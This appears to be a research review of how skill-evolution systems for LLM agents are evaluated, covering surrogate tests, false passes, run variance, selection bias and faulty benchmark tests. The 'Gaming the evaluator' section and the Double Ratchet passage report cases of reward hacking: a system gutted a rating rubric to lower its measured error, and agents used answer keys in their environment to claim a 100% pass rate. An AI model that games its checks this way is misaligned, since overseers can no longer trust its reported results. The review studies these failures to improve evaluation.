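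In an exploratory follow-up, Hamdi and colleagues assigned coding and testing to separate agents. This gave an estimated 88.8% chance of solving a task on all three attempts, compared with at most 78.8% for any single-agent set-up. Separation seems worthwhile, but a surrogate also needs to test enough of the task, because even an independent tester will miss a wrong total if it checks only the column headings.

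### Missing knowledge and benchmark-specific checks

Sometimes the surrogate lacks the knowledge to recognise a correct answer. The two OpenSkill tasks on which it passed completely wrong work involved searching for similar chemicals and translating code. Some of the hidden tests whose purposes it missed checked whether a system of categories was coherent or whether words had been reduced to the right dictionary forms. A surrogate can easily check the structure of these outputs, but it needs expertise to check the content. Searching for published facts helps only if it finds facts that distinguish a good answer from a plausible one.

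The other purposes that the surrogate tests missed were to detect cheating on the benchmark. There is little reason for a surrogate to write such a test, and a user outside the benchmark may not need it. If a solution that doesn't cheat fails one by accident, the disagreement is weak evidence about whether the skill is useful.

Hidden tests can also be wrong. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of faults in the source benchmarks. Of the discarded tasks, 35 came from Terminal-Bench, where the grading software counted skipped tests as passes. An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild old software, found 28 defects in the study's own tests. Of these, 24 caused the tests to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work.

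Some apparent surrogate errors may therefore be errors in the hidden tests. In the scanned-object task, for example, a surrogate that accepted the millimetre reading would have been scored as giving a false pass before the maintainers changed the tests, and as correct afterwards.

### Disagreement between runs

In CoEvoSkills and OpenSkill, the surrogate evaluates the generator's run and the hidden tests evaluate a fresh run, so their results may differ even if both are correct.

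Suppose a surrogate judges every output perfectly, and a skill passes with probability p on each independent run. The surrogate's judgement of one run and the hidden-test result on another agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.75, roughly the rate at which CoEvoSkills' repaired skills passed again in Tan and colleagues' reruns, they agree only 62.5% of the time. Some of the false passes in CoEvoSkills could therefore be due to chance differences between runs.

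Luck is a less convincing explanation for OpenSkill's false passes, because those skills apparently failed all five hidden-test runs. A skill that passes three-quarters of its runs would fail all five about once in a thousand cases, and even one that passes a fifth of its runs would fail all five only about a third of the time. The reproduction gap that reSolve addresses is another possible cause, since the surrogate could correctly pass the generator's output even if every fresh executor fails.

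To separate these causes, researchers could save the files from the generator's run and apply both kinds of test to them. Any disagreement would then come from the tests. Next, researchers could freeze the skill, give it to several fresh executors, and run the hidden tests on each result. The spread of those results would measure luck, and a consistently lower pass rate than the generators' own files had would measure how much the skills had left out. The sample would have to include work that the surrogate rejected, or the study would miss false alarms.

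The first step only requires running the tests again on existing files, with no new attempts at the task. Even that may be unnecessary for reSolve, because its surrogate and the hidden tests already evaluate the same files from every fresh run.

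## Does longer revision against a surrogate make its approval worth less?

Each round of repair gives a faulty skill another chance to pass the surrogate's tests with the fault still in place, so approval should become less informative as revision goes on. There is little direct evidence for this, though, and the first few rounds often make skills better.

### How repair produces false passes

When a surrogate test fails, the generator can fix the underlying fault or change only the part of the output that the test checks. For example, if a test fails because the output has no distance column, adding the column will pass the test even if the distances are wrong. Yan and colleagues found that in 11 of OpenSkill's 25 false passes, the output had a valid structure but incomplete or wrong content, such as a well-formed data file with incorrect numbers.

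The system revises a skill until the tests pass, so it keeps whatever change makes them pass, even if the generator isn't trying to cheat.

Suppose that 20 of 100 skills are correct, and that the surrogate passes 80% of the correct skills and 58% of the faulty ones. Suppose also that further revision raises both pass rates to 90% without correcting any of the faulty skills.

| | Correct skills approved | Faulty skills approved | Chance that an approved skill is correct |
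|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 16 of 20 | About 46 of 80 | 26% |
| After repair | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 20% |

Before repair, a skill has a 20% chance of being correct, or 26% if the surrogate approves it. After repair, the chance is 20% whether or not the surrogate approves it, so approval no longer helps predict whether the skill is correct.

Revision usually fixes some skills too. If 20 of the faulty skills became correct, 40 of the 100 would work, and so would 40% of the approved ones. A user would be better off than before, even though the surrogate's approval would no longer distinguish working skills from faulty ones.

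Later approvals are worth less than early ones if easy faults get fixed first. Suppose half of the failing skills have easy faults, which the generator fixes 50% of the time in each round, and half have hard faults, which it fixes 5% of the time. In each round, any failing skill also has a 10% chance of passing with its fault intact. The share of newly approved skills that work is then 73% in the first round, 57% in the third and 42% in the fifth. If all faults were equally hard to fix, this share would be the same in every round.

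In this example, the total number of working skills still rises every round. Longer revision can lower the true pass rate only by breaking skills that worked, which can happen when a false alarm leads the generator to change a correct skill.

### What happened with reward models

A similar problem arises when developers train a model on scores from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. As training against an imperfect reward model continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

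The formula they fitted for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start.

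*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

The formula can't determine how many times to revise a skill. Skill evolution edits text instead of weights, usually for only a few rounds, and often stops once every surrogate test passes. The surrogate may also change its tests along the way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also uses the term over-optimisation only for the stage at which raising the proxy score strictly lowers the true one, but a surrogate's approval can become uninformative well before that.

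### OpenSkill with more rounds

Yan and colleagues ran the most direct test on skills. They used Claude Opus 4.6 on SocialMaze and limited OpenSkill to at most one, three, five or ten revision rounds. The three-round limit gave the best score.

| Condition | SocialMaze score |
|---|---|
| No skill | 81.6% |
| Up to 3 rounds | 82.7% |
| Up to 5 rounds | 79.9% |
| Up to 10 rounds | 78.0% |

With ten rounds of revision, the agent did 3.6 points worse than with no skill. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting to the surrogate's feedback, but they give no error bars.

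One bad skill could explain the whole 4.7-point decline in the SocialMaze score between three and ten rounds. The score is an average over six subtasks, so a 28-point drop on one of them would be enough. A gap of similar size does appear between methods: AutoSkill, a rival method, scored 26 points below OpenSkill on one subtask while matching or beating it on three others.

If the decline is real, false passes alone can't explain it. OpenSkill stops revising a skill once it passes every surrogate test, so extra rounds change only skills that still fail some tests. Those rounds could lower the score by making these skills worse, because OpenSkill always uses the last version, even if an earlier one was better. Keeping earlier versions might have prevented some of the decline.

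The experiment also doesn't measure how reliable the surrogate's approval was at each limit. To measure this, researchers would need to save every version of each skill, run the hidden tests on all of them, and compare the approved versions from early and late rounds on the same tasks.

### Gaming the evaluator

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives one clearer example of revision exploiting a faulty evaluator. In the system it describes, one model rated code from 1 to 5, and another repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The rating model then returned text without any ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing one. Because the original ratings had been too generous, the 3s were closer to the reference scores on average. The measured error fell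 from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the useless instructions.

In another case, agents found answer keys stored in their environment and got a 100% pass rate when their true rate was 68%. These cases come from one developer's systems, mostly for legal work, with small test suites and single runs. They show that optimisation can find such defects, but not how often it does.

Wahi also warns that if a model keeps its conversation across retries, it accumulates the reviewer's objections and may learn to satisfy the reviewer instead of doing the task. CoEvoSkills and OpenSkill both keep the generator in one long conversation that includes reports of its failures.

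A surrogate that reads only the skill's text, like SkillLift's, has a simpler weakness, because the generator can meet a criterion by adding a sentence that the executor never acts on. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that also revises its own instructions for improving skills. The system added a rule that a fix counts only if a run shows progress on the failure, not if the skill merely mentions the failure. The revised instructions raised the SkillsBench pass rate from 55.9% to 60.7%. The researchers credit the rule, but they didn't isolate its effect because they changed the instructions as a whole.

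In Double Ratchet's report-writing experiment, evolved skills gamed the rubric, and an independent judge caught this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that one detector was enough to fix the problem. After the fix, a judge that considered the task preferred the evolved reports to the pre-evolution ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

The repair seems to have worked, since the reports ended up better than they started. But the 77% leaves out ties, and it doesn't rule out further revision exploiting another weakness. The independent judge was useful partly because the skills hadn't been revised to raise its scores. If those scores had guided every revision, the skills could have come to exploit its weaknesses too.

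The safeguard ablation is more informative about the cause. Removing the safeguards based on trusted reference items made the metric useless, but removing the system's rules for managing its components over time did not. Agreement on unlabelled work is a poor substitute for reference items, because a detector can be perfectly consistent without ever finding a defect.

### When the surrogate becomes easier to satisfy

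Changing the surrogate during revision can help or hurt, depending on what the changes reward. In *DecoEvo*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical, writing and research questions. One model used a skill to answer each question, and a rubric writer with its own skill wrote the criteria for judging the answer.

They compared a fixed rubric writer with two that evolved. For one, the system favoured changes that raised the answers' scores. For the other, it ignored those overall scores and used two audits to find gaps in the rubrics. The first audit checks a rubric against the task's requirements. The second takes two answers with nearly equal scores, has a model choose the better one without seeing the rubric, and then asks what the rubric missed.

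The benchmarks' own rubrics, which were hidden during revision, gave these average scores out of 100:

| Model | No skill | Fixed rubric writer | Evolved to raise scores | Evolved using audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 65.0 |

Evolving the rubric writer to raise scores did worse than leaving it unchanged on all three models, and with GPT-4o it did worse than using no skill. The differences are small but larger than the variation across five runs. This is probably because scores can rise when the criteria get easier as well as when the answers improve. The results are good evidence against rewarding a surrogate for the generator's success, although the experiments didn't test whether the damage grows with more rounds.

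CoEvoSkills avoids this incentive because a false pass leads its surrogate to write harder tests. However, these tests can be stricter about the wrong things, as they were on the exoplanet task.

### Why stopping immediately isn't the answer

*SkillEvolver* (2026) compared one round of skill writing with two and found that the second supplied about two-thirds of the total gain over human-written skills. Running the first version exposed problems, such as missing helper scripts, that weren't visible when the model wrote it.

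Verify by Doing, which revises its checking procedure along with the agent's instructions, also improved over three rounds. Its AutomationBench pass rate rose from 30.0% to 34.3% and then 37.0%. Lin and colleagues gave the initial and final checkers the same six outputs for each task, and choosing with the final checker raised the pass rate by 4.6 points. A surrogate can therefore get better with revision. However, the agent hadn't revised those outputs to satisfy the final checker, so this comparison doesn't measure over-optimisation. They also didn't test longer runs.

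Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, followed skill evolution for up to 20 rounds, using scores on real training tasks instead of a surrogate. Of 21 finished skills that improved on their training tasks, five kept the whole gain on new tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. In 20-round runs of SkillOpt and EvoSkill, scores on new tasks kept up with training scores for software repairs and health questions, but lagged far behind for spreadsheets.

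Two edits from one SkillOpt run show how longer revision against a surrogate can make its approval worth less. In round 2, an edit added general checks of the output, which raised the training score by 2.5 points and the score on new tasks by 10. The skill also instructed the agent to create a summary file when a task required one, and in round 9 an edit changed this to always creating one. That raised the training score by 5 points but lowered the score on new tasks by 5.

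Even accurate tests can therefore give an inflated score on the tasks used for revision. This matters less to someone who needs a skill for only one task, but a surrogate's mistakes add to the problem either way.

### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a surrogate useful during revision, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Remedy | What it requires | Closest test | Result |
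|---|---|---|---|
| Test strengthening | A hidden-test fail after a surrogate pass | CoEvoSkills without its surrogate | Score fell, but the test removed much more than strengthening |
| Realignment with hidden tests | Hidden-test scores for several skills | SkillLift without rubric revision | Score fell by 8.8 to 20.0 points |
| Held-out references | A small set of trusted items | Double Ratchet without reference safeguards | Metric became useless |
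| Early stopping | A round limit or a held-out score | OpenSkill with different round limits | Three rounds did best, with no error bars |

Realignment and held-out references have the best support. SkillLift's result is more direct evidence about the true pass rate, but its reduced version may also have stopped using hidden tests to select skills. Double Ratchet's ablation shows that its metric needed trusted references, but it doesn't show how many would be enough for another kind of work.

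Strengthening the tests makes sense after a false pass, but how much this contributes on its own is unknown. reSolve's new checks for each candidate may also help, since a revision that only satisfies the old assertions may fail the new ones. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether these checks reduce overfitting.

Early stopping takes the least work, but someone has to decide when to stop. The limit that worked best for OpenSkill on SocialMaze may be wrong for other tasks, and a system without hidden tests can't detect when the true score starts to fall. Huang and colleagues found that choosing an earlier version by validation score wouldn't have helped EvoSkill v2 overall. Wahi instead uses a warning that appears when the training score rises but the held-out score doesn't. With a small held-out set, chance could easily trigger the warning or hide a real decline.

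Having a model read the skill is also an unreliable way to decide when to stop revising. Piao and colleagues found that a model judge ranked pairs of finished skills correctly 86% of the time but was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit. It misclassified the helpful round-2 edit as harmful.

Held-out items also lose some of their value if a system consults them repeatedly. A version can pass many accept-or-reject decisions partly because it happens to suit those items. Chen and colleagues therefore report final scores on a separate set of questions not used in revision.

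## How far a single hidden-test pass can be trusted

A user needs a skill that passes nearly every time an agent reads it, but a hidden-test verdict covers only one rollout, so a single pass is weak evidence of that. If we assume that every pass rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for a new skill, then after one pass the expected rate is 67%, and there is still a one-in-four chance that the skill fails more often than it passes.

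A single pass is even weaker evidence when a system keeps trying until it passes. A skill that passes 20% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even if no revision between attempts improves it. The system would then count the skill as a success, although the skill would still fail four times out of five.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Telling a skill that passes 60% of the time from one that passes 70% takes about 350 runs of each, assuming the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the costs per attempt that Vals AI reports, 350 runs would cost between $21 and about $1,700. Four runs on each of SkillsBench's 87 tasks come to 348, so researchers can afford to compare the average results of two methods, but rarely to test whether the skill for one particular task improved.

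Zhang and Long (2026) show in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* that three runs can establish little. They reanalysed 8,769 public SkillsBench runs, in which 13 tasks had lower average scores with human-written skills than without them. None of these losses was statistically significant, while 30 tasks had significant gains. Each combination of model and harness had at most three runs per condition, so they could detect a loss on a single task only if it exceeded roughly 24 to 30 points.

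One manufacturing-control task gained 14.3 points from its skill in one set of runs and lost 9.7 in another, with identical skill files but different models and harnesses. Some skills probably do lower scores, because the agent-task combinations that showed a loss still lost an average of 6.9 points in runs that Zhang and Long had held back. But the data aren't enough to identify which skills are harmful.

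### Why the same skill passes and then fails

To measure this variation, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of 12 agent set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small difference grew into a different approach to the task.

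A pass rate over 87 tasks varies more between runs than one over 500. Tan and colleagues reran their unchanged initial skills five times with GPT-5.5, and the number of tasks solved ranged from 26 to 35 out of 87, a spread of about ten percentage points. The original run, which determined which tasks needed repair, had solved 35.

In the final trials of reSolve, Liu and colleagues gave each finished skill to three fresh executors. On 20 of 85 tasks (23.5%), the reward differed between trials of the same skill. The true share of unreliable skills is probably higher, because a skill that passes 80% of the time will give three identical results about half the time.

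The logs show several reasons why executors given the same skill got different results. In a gravitational-wave task, two executors turned the skill's recipe into a single script and passed. A third found the same files but tried several models of the wave, assembled its results by hand and failed. In a building temperature-control task, all three executors ran the same program, but noise in the simulated sensors led to settling times of 50.0, 58.5 and 77.5, and the run with 77.5 failed. In the earthquake task, one executor never found the skill folder because of how it combined two search commands.

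Most of the variation seems to come from the executor's choices. When Liu and colleagues ran the skills' saved scripts without an agent, only three of 86 tasks had mixed results, compared with 21 when agents used the evolved skills. The scripts also earned slightly more full passes, 177 of 258 against 169. Taking more steps didn't necessarily help an agent. In 11 of 14 tasks with both a full pass and a complete failure, the failed attempt used more steps.

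### Choosing the better skill after seeing the scores

reSolve's headline result depends on its keep-better rule, which the last row of the table applies to the final trials, three for each of 86 tasks.

| Condition | Full passes (of 258) | Tasks with mixed results (of 86) |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 72 | 27 |
| Human-written skills | 148 | 22 |
| Evolved skills alone | 169 | 21 |
| Better condition kept for each task | 188 | 12 |

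Liu and colleagues describe the rule in two ways. They first describe a method that includes the human-written skill among the initial candidates, so the search could choose it before the final trials. But when reporting the results, they say the rule "retains the curated trials" when evolution fails to improve on them. The counts fit the second description, because no task had fewer passes than with its human-written skill. If the choice had come before the final trials, a few tasks would almost certainly have lost a pass by chance.

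The choice therefore used the scored trials, and the resulting bias can be large. If two skills each pass half the time and each is run three times, the better of the two results will average 66%, not 50%.

Judging by the counts, the evolved skills gained about 40 passes on some tasks and lost about 19 on others, and the rule removed all the losses. Some of this was legitimate, because the search produced no skill for nine tasks, and a user could sensibly fall back on the human-written skill there without looking at any scores. The fair count is therefore probably between 169 and 188, an improvement of 8 to 16 points over human-written skills. The drop in tasks with mixed results from 21 to 12 has the same problem, since the rule favours whichever skill happened to pass all three trials.

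Zhang and Long found the same kind of bias in a rule that skips a skill when the agent already does well without it. The rule appeared to add 1.7 to 2.8 points on the public SkillsBench runs. But it still appeared to add 3.5 to 6.1 points after they shuffled the labels showing which runs had used a skill, so that skills could make no difference. When they decided when to skip a skill using some runs and scored those decisions on others, they found no significant gain. reSolve could likewise choose between the two skills on one set of trials and report the results of another.

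### Which repairs survive a replay

Tan and colleagues tested their own method and two rivals by freezing the skills each method returned for the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had initially failed, then replaying each skill three times with fresh executors.

| Skills | Tasks repaired originally | Average tasks passed per replay | Share of repairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial skill | 0 | 7.0 | – |
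| SkillRevise | 17 | 7.3 | 41.2% |
| CoEvoSkills | 17 | 13.0 | 76.5% |
| SkillPlumber | 24 | 22.0 | 86.1% |

The initial skills failed all 52 tasks at first but passed an average of seven when rerun. SkillRevise's finished skills did hardly any better. Its 17 repairs are also close to what luck alone would produce, since the unchanged initial skills passed 16 of these tasks at least once in five reruns. SkillRevise and CoEvoSkills tied on the original count of repairs, but only CoEvoSkills clearly improved its skills.

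The replays exclude the 35 tasks that the initial skills passed on the first run, and some of those passes were also lucky. In five reruns of all 87 tasks, the initial skills averaged 31.2 passes. If seven of those came from the 52 tasks that first failed, about 24 came from the 35 that first passed. Adding 24 to the replay averages gives a rough estimate of how many tasks would pass in a single fresh run.

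| Method | Tasks solved as reported (of 87) | Estimate for one fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| SkillRevise | 52 | 31 or 32 |
| CoEvoSkills | 52 | 37 |
| SkillPlumber | 59 | 46 |

GPT-5.5 solved 39 tasks in its only run without skills, so on this estimate only SkillPlumber's skills helped. That comparison is uncertain, because the run without skills could have been lucky and CoEvoSkills ran without its usual background documents. Still, the usual way of counting seems to have added 13 to 20 tasks to each method's total.

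### Whether surrogate screening selects steadier skills

CoEvoSkills may have kept more of its repairs than SkillRevise because its skills have to succeed twice, first on the generator's run and then on a fresh one. If half the candidates pass 90% of the time and half pass 30%, a skill that has passed one run will pass the next 75% of the time on average, and one that has passed two will do so 84% of the time. A surrogate that judged the generator's run accurately would provide the extra pass. CoEvoSkills also used about half as many hidden-test verdicts as SkillRevise, so it had fewer chances to stop on a lucky pass.

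But SkillPlumber has no surrogate and kept a larger share of its repairs than CoEvoSkills did. Removing SkillPlumber's coverage labels made no difference to that share, which was 86.0% without them. A generator that investigates each failure thoroughly can apparently produce steady skills without screening. The surrogate's failure reports may have helped CoEvoSkills more than the requirement to pass the surrogate's tests did. The comparison can't settle this, because each of the two rival methods had only 17 repairs to replay and they had repaired different tasks.

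### CoEvoSkills during and after evolution

During evolution, 75 of Zhang and colleagues' 85 tasks (88%) got a perfect hidden-test score. The finished skills later averaged 71.1%, or about 60 tasks per run. If the other ten tasks contributed nothing, the 75 successful skills passed again about 81% of the time. This is close to the 76.5% that Tan and colleagues measured with another model and a modified version of the method.

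Luck during evolution probably explains much of the 17-point drop, but the lack of background documents in the final evaluation may also have contributed. A skill that omitted something important from its document could have passed during evolution and failed later. Lack of time is an unlikely cause, since the final runs had a longer time limit.

Zhang and colleagues also plot the pass rate by round, which reaches 75% at round five. The share of tasks passed at least once should have reached 88% by then, because no task gets more than five hidden-test rounds. They may have rerun each round's skills for the plot, but they don't explain the 75%. The 71.1% pass rate is the best guide to what a user should expect, because it comes from repeated runs after revision had ended.

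Some skills are steadier than this average. The exoplanet skill passed all five of its fresh trials, but a skill with a true pass rate of 55% would do that about one time in 20. A skill must pass 14 trials in a row to show with 95% confidence that its true pass rate is at least 80%.

### Stopping and scoring with the same tests

Replays correct for luck, but they don't show whether a skill works only on the inputs and tests used to develop it. CoEvoSkills, reSolve and SkillPlumber use the same hidden tests, on the same input files, to decide when to stop revising a skill and to score the finished version. A skill that contained the right answer to a task would pass every replay of that task.

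Tan and colleagues reply that this is deliberate, because they intend these skills for reuse on the same task. They compare revising a skill to repairing a program against its own tests. On this view, testing a skill on other, held-out tasks would measure something it was never meant to do.

The comparison with a program is reasonable, but programmers usually repair programs to work on new inputs. A company that settles its orders every month repeats the same task with a different order file. A skill that converts euros would still be useful next month, but one that stores last month's total would not. If the inputs never change, the user could save the first correct output. The replays therefore show that a skill works consistently, which matters, but not that reusing it would benefit anyone.

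SkillLearnBench would allow a better test because it groups its tasks into families of related instances. Tan and colleagues used 50 instances from ten families and revised a separate skill for each instance. Researchers could instead revise a skill on one instance and score it on the others in the family, which would keep the purpose the same while changing the details.

Tan and colleagues tested whether skills revised with GPT-5.5 help other models. With these skills, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 17 of the 52 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 18, whereas each solved nine with its own initial skills. Much of the skills' content is therefore useful to more than one executor. But the inputs and tests were the same, so this result doesn't answer the objection.

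### Faults in SkillsBench's own tests

A consistent pass is also only as reliable as the tests. Zhang and Long compared the instructions, reference solutions, tests and human-written skills in SkillsBench and found three tasks whose tests require something that the instruction omits but the skill supplies.

One is the earthquake task. They calculated the distance to the plate boundary in three ways and ran the official tests on each answer.

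| Method | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Great circle on a sphere | 3,552.98 km | Fail |
| Web Mercator map projection | 4,152.56 km | Fail |
| EPSG:4087 map projection | 3,878.27 km | Pass |

The instruction requires the agent to use map projections but doesn't specify which, while the human-written skill specifies EPSG:4087. Li and colleagues attributed the agent's rejected answer of 3,562 km to a wrong boundary coordinate, but that answer is within 0.3% of the great-circle distance, so the missing projection probably accounts for nearly all of the error. Flat maps stretch some distances, so the rejected answer was probably a better measurement of distance over the Earth's surface than the accepted one.

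If a surrogate approved 3,553 km here, the false pass would count as its error, even though more careful checking could not have revealed which projection to use. SkillPlumber's generator abandoned this task after four revisions.

In the second task, on protein data, the instruction calls for Excel formulas, but the tests read only the values stored beside them. Zhang and Long submitted two workbooks with the same 143 formulas. The one with stored values passed all six tests, and the one without them passed three. In the third task, the one on stations at risk of flooding, the skill defines a flood but the instruction never does. Zhang and Long found this fault by reading the code and did not confirm it with a test run.

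These three tasks account for 17% of the total gain from human-written skills in their data. Without them, the average gain falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points. For skill evolution, the faults matter mainly because a generator can use its whole budget searching for an unstated rule. Even if it finds the rule, the resulting skill may be no more useful outside the benchmark.

SkillsBench's main safeguard, running the reference solution against the tests, can't catch such faults because the solution and the tests share the same assumption. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes a better check, solving each case exactly as the instruction prescribes and measuring the resulting error. Its researchers had initially blamed the model for all but one of the defects they later found in their own tests.

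### Audits of other benchmarks

Such faults are common elsewhere. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that 480 of 731 tasks (66%) in an earlier version of a coding benchmark needed repair or removal. Some tests checked for unstated behaviour, some contradicted the instruction, and some missed part of the required change. In an example from OpenAI's review of coding benchmarks, the prompt shows text with one leading space but the hidden tests require two, so a model that copied the prompt's example exactly would fail.

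A pass is less trustworthy when the tests are too lenient, as a fail is when they are too strict. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that looked for lenient tests by running deliberately damaged solutions. On DeepSWE, a software benchmark, 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece of its code change removed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line work, six of 66 tasks accepted an output that reviewers confirmed was defective.

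Lenient tests are a particular risk in skill evolution because a system that stops at the first pass will also stop at the first wrong answer the tests accept. The faults that Zhang and Long confirmed in SkillsBench make the affected tests too strict. Researchers could look for lenient tests with little effort by running damaged versions of the benchmark's 87 reference solutions and checking whether any pass. Zhang and Long have also published corrected instructions for the three faulty tasks, so researchers could repeat skill evolution with the missing requirements stated.
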